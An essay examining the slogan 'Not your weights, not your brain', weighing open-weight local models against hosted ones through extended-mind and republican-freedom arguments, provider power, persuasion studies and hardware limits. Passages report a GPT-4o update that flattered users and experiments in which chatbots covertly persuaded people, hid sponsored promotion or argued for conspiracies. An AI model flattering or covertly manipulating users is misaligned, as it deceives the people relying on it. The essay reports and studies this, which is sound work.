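# "Not your weights, not your brain": the case for locally run open models

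## What the slogan says and where it came from

"Not your weights, not your brain" is a slogan attributed to Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI and led Tesla's computer-vision team. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. People who don't have them can use the model only through a company's servers, and the company can alter the model, raise the price, keep a record of what they type or close their accounts. The slogan implies that people who do part of their thinking with such a model have given the company some control over that thinking, and that they would keep that control if they ran a model on their own computer.

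### Weights, and whose computer runs them

A running language model is essentially a large file of weights and a short program that does arithmetic with them. The program splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. None of this needs an internet connection or help from the developer, the organisation that trained the model. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights. They take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a program of under 500 lines can run the model.

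Meta let people download that file, which makes Llama 2 an open-weight model. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, keeps a few open-weight models on a USB stick in case civilisation collapses, and likens them to "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the file private, and users send text to a server and get text back.

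"Open source" is a narrower term than "open-weight", but people disagree about how much narrower. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) describes this disagreement on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Some members reserved the term for models released with their training data and code, so that others could rebuild them from scratch. Others thought open code for running the model was enough. They compared weights to the icons in an ordinary program, which software licences have never required anyone to supply. A more pragmatic group cared little about the definition because retraining a large model costs far more than they could spend. One of them called a model's source "economically useless" compared with its weights. The pragmatists' focus on what people can use is the relevant one for the slogan, because a person with the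 weights and enough hardware can run the model whether or not anyone has published the data.

Where the model runs is a separate matter. A local model runs on hardware that its user controls. A hosted model runs on the servers of a provider, who may or may not be the developer. Outsiders can use a closed model only in hosted form, but an open-weight model can be hosted too, so a person can use one without downloading anything. In June 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax launched its M3 model through an API, an interface through which customers' programs send requests to the company's servers. It also promised downloadable weights, according to Louie's *Open Models Find Their Role as Agent Token Bills Rise*. A customer who stays with the API depends on MiniMax's servers much as a Claude user depends on Anthropic's, except that other providers can offer the same model once they have the weights.

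Running a model locally requires enough memory to hold its weights, and that memory must be fast because the computer reads through the weights again for each token. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke calculated the speed of a phone that must fetch about 175 gigabytes of weights at 3 gigabytes a second. Even if quantisation halved the file size, each token would take around 30 seconds. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which somewhat reduces quality. A model with 27 billion weights needs 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 13.5 at 4 bits. Willison, writing about Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B, calls 27 billion "an excellent size" for a reasonably equipped laptop.

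Smaller devices can run smaller models, but the results are worse. An article that Willison quotes describes running Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights, on a battered iPhone 12, where it went off on tangents and made things up constantly.

### The Bitcoin maxim

The slogan's wording follows a cryptocurrency maxim, "Not your keys, not your Bitcoin," by Andreas Antonopoulos, a writer and lecturer on Bitcoin. The press reported his line in August 2016, after thieves stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. Variants such as "not your keys, not your coins" are now common.

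A private key is a secret number used to sign transfers of particular bitcoins, and the Bitcoin network rejects any transfer of those coins without that signature. Customers who leave their bitcoin at an exchange usually leave the keys there too, so they hold only an entry in the exchange's accounts, a claim that the exchange will pay if it can and chooses to. After a theft, Bitfinex spread the loss across all its customers and cut their balances by about 36%, including those of people whose coins had not been stolen.

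In the AI version, weights take the place of keys, and a user of a hosted model takes the place of the exchange's customer. Whether weights and keys are similar enough for this comparison is a separate question. The slogan also replaces Antonopoulos's "Bitcoin" with "brain", a bolder change because it treats the AI as part of the user's mind. "Not your weights, not your model" would be close to a truism, so most of what is contestable in the slogan comes from the word "brain".

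### Karpathy's "cognitive core"

The research institute Envisioning credits Karpathy with the phrase. Its glossary entry, *Cognitive Core* (2026), calls it a "quip" and connects it with a proposal he made in mid-2025, but does not show that he was the first to use it. Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025) dates the proposal to a post on X on 27 June 2025.

The post was about small models. Its opening line, quoted in a note to the LessWrong forum post *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, describes a race to build a model of a few billion parameters (another name for weights) that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". That same week, the newsletter ExoBrain (2025) gave Karpathy's example of a model that would not have memorized that William the Conqueror died in 1087 but could look up the date. Storing fewer facts would let the model fit on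 an ordinary computer, where it would run all the time. Envisioning compares its role to that of an operating system's kernel, the layer between a computer's programs and its hardware.

The rest of the design, as Envisioning lists it, follows from having little room. The model would take in and produce text, images and sound. Its user could adjust its capability and have it reason longer on hard problems. It would rely heavily on other software for whatever it had not stored. It would also have slots for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that the computer trains on the user's own material while the main weights stay fixed. These would let the model adapt to one person without that person's data leaving the machine. When connected, it would send any parts it had low confidence in to larger models in the cloud.

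That last feature affects how to read the slogan. The user would hold the weights of the cognitive core, which is always running and decides when to consult hosted models.

Envisioning's reasons for running a model locally are low latency (the model answers without a round trip to a server), direct access to one's own data, the ability to keep working offline, and sovereignty. Running locally also costs less and exposes less private data. The slogan expresses the sovereignty argument, which Envisioning says "has no settled framework yet". Most of the other reasons are practical conveniences that a person could value without holding any view about brains.

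Envisioning says that Karpathy coined the "cognitive core" framing, but the idea was already circulating. Goedecke traces it to at least the year before, and notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described it as a company goal about two months before Goedecke wrote. Goedecke also doubts that a model can reason well once it has lost most of its facts.

### What Karpathy has said since

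In April 2026 Karpathy returned to the subject of control. He had been using language models to build personal reference works. He put articles, papers and images into a folder, and a model turned them into a wiki of linked text files, which it kept up to date and used to answer his questions. One of these wikis had grown to about 100 articles and 400,000 words. When another user made an encyclopedia of his own life the same way, Karpathy (2026) explained why he preferred this to an AI service that supposedly gets to know its customers over time. The user can open the wiki and see exactly what information the AI has. The files sit on the user's own computer, in formats that any program can read. The user can also use any AI with them, which would "keep the AI companies on their toes".

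Karpathy named Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which both run closed models, among the AIs that a user might bring. Here he wanted people to own the record of themselves and treat the model as a replaceable part. He mentioned the stronger version, in which a user trains an open model on the wiki until it "knows" that user in its weights, only as a possibility to consider. A person who keeps the files and uses a hosted model can leave a provider without losing anything they have built up, but the provider still receives whatever the model reads.

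Karpathy has not strictly followed the slogan. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview excerpted in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, that for some questions he pastes his entire code repository into GPT-5 Pro, a closed model he called "the oracle". In a June 2026 remark about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), he described working software as something that "increasingly comes out on a tap".

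By then Karpathy, who is credited with the slogan, worked for Anthropic, which does not let the public download Claude's weights. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he announced the move on 19 May 2026 and joined the pre-training team, which carries out the large training runs behind Claude. His role was to start a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research.

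In July 2026, 量子位's *卡帕西删除Anthropic简介，入职68天疑似已离职*, a Chinese news report, described an open letter supporting open-weight models, signed by 25 companies and institutions including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic had not signed by the time of the report. Two days after the letter appeared, Karpathy removed Anthropic from his X profile, and people online guessed that he had resigned over it. He replied that he had not left.

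### Why people were already running models at home

People ran models locally before the slogan existed, and the best account of why they do it is Lee and colleagues' study of r/LocalLLaMA. The researchers collected about 52,500 posts and over 730,000 comments from the forum, covering 10 March 2023 to 30 January 2025. Software sorted the posts into 56 topics by similarity of wording. The researchers picked 23 topics relevant to their questions, then read the most-discussed threads in those topics for recurring themes. The paper gives the final sample as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another. One researcher did all the coding, and the team met regularly to challenge the interpretations.

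A study of this kind can show that members gave a certain reason, but not how common that reason is, even within the forum, because busy threads over-represent whatever people like to argue about. The forum also attracts people who are already interested in local models.

Members repeatedly raised reliability. One complained that a provider had changed a hosted model without notice and broken their workflow, and another got wildly different answers to the same prompt. Weights stored on a user's own disk don't change until the user replaces them. Privacy was a related motive. Members did not want to send code or personal data to a company that would profit from it, and one was using a model in therapy, where patient confidentiality ruled out a hosted service.

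Members also called the safeguards on closed models paternalistic, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They valued open-weight models retrained to refuse less, and used them for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things.

Cost was an argument both for and against running models locally. Once someone owns the hardware, another experiment costs only electricity, which encourages tinkering. One member estimated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had used $20 of electricity, compared with $400 for the cheapest API. But another calculated that a computer with Apple's M4 chip would have to run "at its absolute limit" for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models.

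The two figures are compatible, because the first leaves out the price of the machine. At a saving of $380 a job, a computer that cost, say, $3,800 would pay for itself after ten jobs, but very few people have that much text to process. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 45 years to get through 8 billion tokens, so the saving goes to people who process text in bulk and keep the hardware busy. For a person who asks a few dozen questions a day, the six-year estimate is the better guide, though probably a generous one. Members calculated both figures themselves, in January 2025 or earlier, and prices may have changed since.

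The main deterrents for members were difficult setup and lower quality. To set up a local model, they had to find the right pieces in scattered code repositories and get them to work together. One member, who ran Firefox on a private machine without difficulty, asked why a language model should be harder. Lee and colleagues report that members found open models generally weaker than closed ones, notably in languages other than English, though some open models did better at niche tasks. Hosted services were also cheaper for very long inputs.

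The forum data end five months before Karpathy's post, so the members did not get their motives from it. Privacy and low running costs appear both in their threads and in Envisioning's account of the cognitive core. The slogan's claim about the brain, that a hosted AI gives its provider a hold on its users' thinking, has no such clear counterpart in the threads. Members talked about control over their data and about tools that behave the same way from day to day. They came closest to the claim when they complained that filters let a company decide what they could write or ask about.

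## The argument that using a hosted AI gives away control of one's thinking

The slogan states a conclusion and leaves out the steps that lead to it. A reasonable reconstruction has four premises:

1. For some people, an AI does part of their thinking.
2. The provider of a hosted model can read what those people type, change the model, raise its price or withdraw it.
3. Anyone who has that power over part of a person's thinking reduces the person's control of their own mind.
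4. A person who holds the weights is free of that power.

If all four premises are true, these people have a strong reason to use local models, though a better reason, such as the higher quality of a hosted model, can still outweigh it. The argument does not apply to someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe. Premise 4 depends on what home hardware and software can do, while the other three are about minds, companies and freedom.

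### Whether an AI can do part of a person's thinking

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers argued in *The extended mind* (1998) that some thinking takes place outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, whose players must judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Rotating the shape in the imagination takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, so players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers propose that if people would call a process thinking when it happened inside the head, they should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

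Clark and Chalmers extend this from processes to beliefs in their most famous example. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to deny that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. They add a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there instead.

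Four features make the notebook count as part of Otto's mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at its contents, and he automatically accepts what he reads there. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, which is why it is there, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last feature is necessary.

A chatbot does rather badly on this list. Its heaviest users may consult it before most decisions and reach it within seconds, but many people check its answers, and users can't have already accepted an answer that the model has only just generated. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail too, except perhaps for someone "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". Karpathy's wiki of personal files resembles Otto's notebook much more than any language model does.

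But the list is a test for beliefs, and people mostly use a language model as Tetris players use the button, to get mental work done, such as comparing two options or finding a flaw in an argument. For processes like these, Clark and Chalmers mainly require the tool to be reliably available when needed. A chatbot that a programmer reasons with all day could meet that standard.

A provider can always switch off a hosted model, but that doesn't prove the model lies outside the user's mind. Clark and Chalmers considered a similar worry, that someone might take away the notebook Otto uses as his memory. They answered that a surgeon might tamper with the brain of Inga, who relies on ordinary memory, and that this mere possibility does not deprive her of her beliefs.

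Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reject the whole approach. They argue that a thing does not become part of a mind by interacting with one, however closely, and joke that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician is using it. Similarly, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are not part of the muscle. They think a process counts as cognitive only if it involves states that have meaning in their own right, unlike ink in a notebook, which has meaning only because people have agreed what the words stand for. They also think the evidence so far points to a distinctive kind of processing that happens only in brains.

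Some of that evidence is out of date. Adams and Aizawa contrasted brains, which can handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions, with personal computers, phones and CD players, which could not. Software now routinely does both, though they could still reply that it does so differently from a brain. Their requirement about meaning is hard to apply to a language model, because philosophers disagree about whether the numbers inside one mean anything by themselves. Clark answered them in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, and Piredda (2017) renewed the defence in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*.

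The case against hosted AI does not depend on whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Someone who denies that it is can still agree that Otto relies on it, and that anyone who changes 53rd Street to 51st Street in it will send him to the wrong place. Because he depends on the notebook so heavily, whoever controls it can influence what he concludes and does.

The literal claim adds moral weight. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes matter as much as interfering with the person. If so, altering a model that somebody thinks with could be like altering their brain. If the model is only a tool they depend on, altering it is more like secretly rewriting a colleague's notes, which is still bad.

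How many people depend on AI this heavily is an empirical question. An article from the Prindle Institute cites X users who regularly ask the chatbot Grok to check other people's claims, and an MIT experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker neural connectivity. The finding fits premise 1, since one would expect a brain to do less while a model does some of the work. But weaker connectivity does not by itself show that those people could no longer write an essay alone, and a provider would have the most leverage over people who could not.

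### What providers can do, and have done

A provider's ability to read what users type is most dangerous for people with powerful enemies. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a November 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy, opens with an imaginary dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest and can't do it in time without an AI. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her plans, her government can ask the company for them, and a spy or rogue employee could steal them. Alex Gladstein, who wrote the essay and works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists in AI tools, notes that the big AI companies describe their compliance with government requests in their transparency reports. Closed models also generally require a card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes many people under authoritarian governments.

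This is the strongest privacy case for local models. A customer who trusts the courts may be content that a company hands over data only when the law requires it, but that doesn't protect a dissident whose government uses the law against her. Gladstein overstates the benefit when he writes as if a local model removed all fear of a leak, since someone can still seize or hack a laptop. He also concedes that models small enough for a phone can't yet power the assistants that activists need.

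Most people have less to fear from someone reading their chats, but they often assume more privacy than they have. Micah Lee (2026), in *Just say no to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that opting out of training does not stop the company from looking at a customer's chats. Lee, a security engineer, also describes how ZCode, a coding tool from the Chinese company Z.ai, took source code its users had never offered, silently uploading it from their computers to Alibaba's cloud. Z.ai also develops the open-weight GLM models, which Lee recommends using without opening an account with the company.

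In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI says it began to reverse the update three days later. It had not intended these effects, and users had not asked for the update and could not refuse it. For those three days, people who used ChatGPT to test their ideas got worse criticism than they had the week before, and many would have had no reason to suspect it.

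GPT-4o is also the best-known case of a withdrawal. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it within days for paying customers after they protested, and removed it again in February 2026. Users could not keep a copy because OpenAI had never released the weights. A provider can also block particular uses of a model. Micah Lee complains that automated monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic cut off conversations that look like hacking, often by mistake, while customers the companies have approved get looser limits.

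Premise 2 is nevertheless too broad. It is true of a closed model on an ordinary server, but only partly true of an open model hosted by a careful provider. No single provider can withdraw an open-weight model that others also host, and some providers can't easily read what their customers type. Micah Lee recommends Tinfoil, a company that runs open-weight models in secure enclaves. These are sealed-off areas of a computer designed to keep even the machine's operator from seeing the data inside, and customers can check remotely what software is running there. Lee calls enclaves imperfect but a meaningful improvement.

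### Power that nobody uses

Most users suffer none of this on most days, but premise 3 implies that they have still lost some control. The best support for this premise is the republican theory of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has done more than anyone to develop. The theory is named after a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* introduces the republican view of freedom with an example of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, and a slave who learns to keep the master in a good mood becomes freer still. Many people find that absurd. On Pettit's view, people are free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The master has that capacity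 whether or not he uses it, so the slaves are unfree.

Suppose Otto's landlord keeps the notebook for him. The landlord hands it over whenever Otto asks, and could alter any entry but never does. Otto reaches the museum every time, so if only interference counts, he has lost nothing. But where he goes tomorrow depends on the landlord's goodwill, and if he knows this, he may hesitate to complain about the rent. He would also struggle to notice a change to the notebook, because he trusts whatever is written in it, and that trust was one of the features that made it count as part of his mind.

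Otto does not seem to have full control of his thinking in this arrangement, so the example supports premise 3. Others have applied Pettit's idea directly to AI. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary power, and *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a dissertation, argues that the developers of AI systems used in fields such as healthcare dominate the people who use them.

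But people also depend on doctors, libraries and search engines, and few feel enslaved. Pettit can reply that power over someone is objectionable only when it is arbitrary, or uncontrolled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two accounts of what controls power. On the first, effective rules that everyone concerned knows about must constrain it, even if circumstances change. On the second, the people subject to the power must control it themselves. Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob has power over Andrea, but he answers to her for how he uses it.

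Doctors pass the first test fairly well. They need licences, owe their patients confidentiality and can be taken to court, and a patient can get a second opinion. A library can remove a book but can't easily rewrite it for one reader. Search engines are harder to excuse, because the company that runs one can reorder the results without telling anyone. To be consistent, a defender of premise 3 should probably accept that search companies have some of the same power as AI providers.

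An AI provider's obligations to its users fall somewhere between a doctor's and a landlord's. In many countries, privacy law limits what the provider may do with people's chats. Its contract with users protects them less, because the provider usually writes the contract and keeps the right to change it.

Competition makes customers less dependent on a provider, though it leaves the provider's power over the model unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts reducing dependence as a way to reduce domination. How much competition helps depends on what a customer would lose by leaving. Customers would lose little if they followed Karpathy's suggestion to keep their own files and use any AI with them, but they could lose a lot if they had years of conversations in one company's account.

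Some philosophers doubt that unused power matters in itself. Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that "domination" is just an obscure name for being insecure against interference. Pettit replies that slaves with an exceptionally kind master may be quite secure, but they still have a master. If the critics are right, a user of hosted AI has lost little as long as the provider is unlikely to interfere, whereas on Pettit's view a low chance of interference doesn't settle how much the user has lost. On either view it matters how far a provider could change what people think, because a provider whose changes to the AI never affected users' thinking would have no power over it.

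### How far a provider could change what people think

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence in a field experiment. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

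The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, those shifts are 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The result is reassuring for anyone who fears that a company could secretly remake its users' politics. The effect may have been small partly because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert version had few chances to influence their views. A shift of 1 point is far from control of anyone's mind, though it could still matter across a large population (among 50 million users, it would be half a million people).

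The experiment concerned an opinion that people already held on one political subject. But people often delegate questions to an AI when they have no view yet. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a choice of this kind in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

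| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Chance alone would give about 20%. When the chatbot hid its purpose, only 14.6% of people reported noticing any bias. The stakes were low, since only about a third of participants kept their book when Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead. People may be more careful when they choose a doctor or a mortgage. Even so, the readers were in much the same position as Otto with his landlord. They asked for help with a decision, and whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions changed what many of them decided.

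Open conversation with a model can also shift people's beliefs about facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Average belief moved substantially in whichever direction the model argued, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterward than those who heard the case against it.

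Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections reversed the effect, that an instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened it, and that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy. These measures protect well against outsiders who misuse a model, but less well against its provider, which can rewrite the instructions. A user who suspects nothing also has no reason to look for a correction.

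*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than championship debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cautions that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. That is a good answer to fears about political campaigns, which have to find an audience. The provider of a popular chatbot already has an audience, although the covert experiment suggests that this is not enough to persuade people when they are talking to the chatbot about something else.

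On this evidence, a provider would have little covert influence over settled political opinions but a good deal over choices people ask its model to help them make. The researchers wrote the instructions in all these experiments, so they measured what a provider could do and did not observe a provider doing it.

### Keys and weights

The comparison with Bitcoin is right about permission, because someone with a private key can spend bitcoin, and someone with a model's weights and a good enough computer can run the model, without asking a company.

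The slogan's comparison with cryptocurrency keys is misleading about ownership. A private key gives its holder exclusive control of scarce coins. Anyone who copies the key can spend them, so the owner must keep it secret, and an owner who loses the only copy loses the coins for good. Copying a model's weights takes nothing away from anyone who already has them. Millions of people can run the same file at once, and anyone who loses it can download it again as long as somebody still offers it. Since the weights aren't exclusive, "your weights" can only mean a copy that no company can alter or take back.

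Chats, notes and any adapter trained on them are more like a private key, because they belong to one person who has good reason to keep them secret.

When Bitcoin users move their coins from an exchange to a key of their own, nobody else gains access to anything. But a developer that publishes weights so that Gladstein's dissident can use them privately also gives them to everyone else, including people who want to do harm.

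## What holding the weights secures and what it leaves to others

Premise 4, that a person who holds the weights is free of the provider's power, is very nearly true when the model runs on that person's own computer. But an ordinary computer can't run the best models, and the developer that made the weights keeps some power.

### What a local copy secures

A local model works offline, so prompts never have to leave the machine, and it stays the same until its user replaces or retrains it. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) that once a developer has published a model, no one can cut off people who have the computing power to run it. They contrast this with the export controls that the US government temporarily imposed on two of Anthropic's closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

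The software around the weights is a weaker point. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found malicious code packaged with some models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them. Many people also use a model as an agent that searches the web, opens files and runs commands. Its search terms go to a search engine even when the model is local. Micah Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, warns that an agent could delete or share a user's data, and suggests running it in a sealed-off virtual computer that holds only the files it needs.

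Nobody else can change a model that a user runs locally, even to repair it. When an update made GPT-4o flatter people, OpenAI could undo it for everyone. But developers have no established way to send repairs to copies that people already run, according to Zingg and colleagues, and quick fixes such as a little extra training often fail to remove a flaw. Someone running a faulty local model has to hear about the problem and then usually wait for a better model.

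### What a home computer can run

The weights' size in memory, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by 8. A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each needs 4 gigabytes (GB), and one with 70 billion needs 35 GB. The conversation takes up some more memory.

Speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the computer can read from memory each second. The computer reads the weights for every token, so its top speed is the bandwidth divided by the bytes it reads per token. At 100 GB a second, the 8-billion-parameter model can produce at most 25 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, while the 70-billion-parameter model produces fewer than 3.

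Many recent models avoid part of this problem with a design called mixture of experts, which divides most of the weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which runs at a useful speed on a good laptop. It uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token.

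Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026. It has the same design on a much larger scale, with 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are in use at a time (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

| Model | Weights used per token | Memory needed at 4 bits | Top speed at 100 GB a second |
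|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | all | 4 GB | 25 tokens a second |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | about 3 billion | 17.5 GB | about 67 |
| 70 billion weights | all | 35 GB | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 1.9, if it fitted in memory |

Kimi's top speed is not much lower than the 70-billion model's, but it needs 40 times the memory because there is no way to predict which groups the next token will use. The weights could be stored on a solid-state drive instead, but if the drive read 7 GB a second, each token would take about 7 seconds and a 300-word answer about 50 minutes.

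Further quantisation doesn't help enough. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot already published in a 4-bit format, according to SemiAnalysis. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses most of K3 to 2.5 bits per weight, but even that is meant for a server with eight data-centre chips. At 2.5 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights still take up 875 GB. Memory also became more expensive in 2026.

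### How far behind the local user is

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average gap since January at four months. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), updated in September, repeats Epoch's figure and adds an estimate of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

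Raschka (2026) gives newer figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, based on when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on one index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

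Broad indexes may overstate how well open models perform. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. The wider gap on private questions would make sense if the developers of open models had trained more heavily on material resembling the public tests. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models also trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

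All these figures are for models that hardly anyone can run at home. Mozilla puts the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Considering only models that fit on one server lowers the top score by ten points, and considering only those that fit on a single graphics chip lowers it by 23. So a person with one graphics chip gives up far more performance by running the model at home than by choosing open weights.

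In time, the local user's loss is probably closer to a year than to four months. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the best models of a year earlier or less. Raffel points out that Qwen3.6 35B-A3B scores about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from September 2025 that many programmers relied on. (Raffel's post carries the date June 2025 but discusses later models.)

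### Whether small models can reason without the facts

Raffel expects local models to become "good enough" for most work soon, whether or not the gap closes. The next step would be a model trained for one person (a "Colin model" in Raffel's case) that would write in that person's voice and match their tastes. Raffel worries that AI companies will collect the pay that workers used to earn. If others could use someone's model only by working with that person, the model would make the person more valuable instead.

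Karpathy's cognitive core is a more extreme hope, because it would leave out most facts to fit on a small machine. Small models in general do offer some reason for optimism. Goedecke notes that GPT-3, with probably 175 billion weights, scored about 44% on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions, while a much later Gemma model with 3 billion scored about 65%.

Goedecke attributes part of this improvement to distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. The small model learns much more from each example than it would from ordinary text, because it is trained on the probability the large model assigned to every possible next token, not only on the token that came next.

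Goedecke still doubts that anyone can separate reasoning from knowledge. People learn how to reason from particular cases, and a model that has lost those cases may lose the method too. Good reasoning may also need abstract concepts that take up a lot of space in a model. Goedecke cites Anthropic research in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model also had patterns for "animal" and "pet".

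Results published for another purpose allow a rough test. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) ran the same benchmarks on Qwen3.5-397B and on Qwen3.6-35B, the laptop model above, which has less than a tenth as many weights.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 76.2 | 58.8 |
| General reasoning | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| Maths | 94.9 | 87.5 |

The small model did much worse on facts and only somewhat worse on reasoning, which is consistent with the idea of a cognitive core. The comparison is imperfect because the small model is also newer, and five points on one benchmark may mean more than five on another. The small model also has about ten times as many weights as the one Karpathy described. I take this result as evidence against a sudden collapse of reasoning when a model knows fewer facts.

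 It does not touch Goedecke's milder prediction, that the most useful models will always know a good deal.

Goedecke's other objection is that people's standards keep rising. People once thought GPT-3.5 on a phone would be transformative. By the time Goedecke wrote, small models had passed that level but remained "mostly toys" because the large hosted models were so much better. The gap matters a lot to a programmer whose colleagues use the best model available, but less to someone who wants to think through a divorce in private, and perhaps less to most businesses. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes Dhruv Amin, who runs a company that builds apps with AI, as saying that using the strongest models for every task is like "chartering a jet to cross the street".

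### What stays with the developer

A person who downloads a model also gets the developer's choices about what it should say. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, made this complaint, among others, in a report on Chinese open-weight models released on 20 November 2026 (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

Airbnb, one of the companies the chairmen investigated, comes close to following the slogan. It runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States and has paid Alibaba nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The chairmen accept that this greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. But they argue, in the report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), that a company adopting a model also adopts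 its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices".

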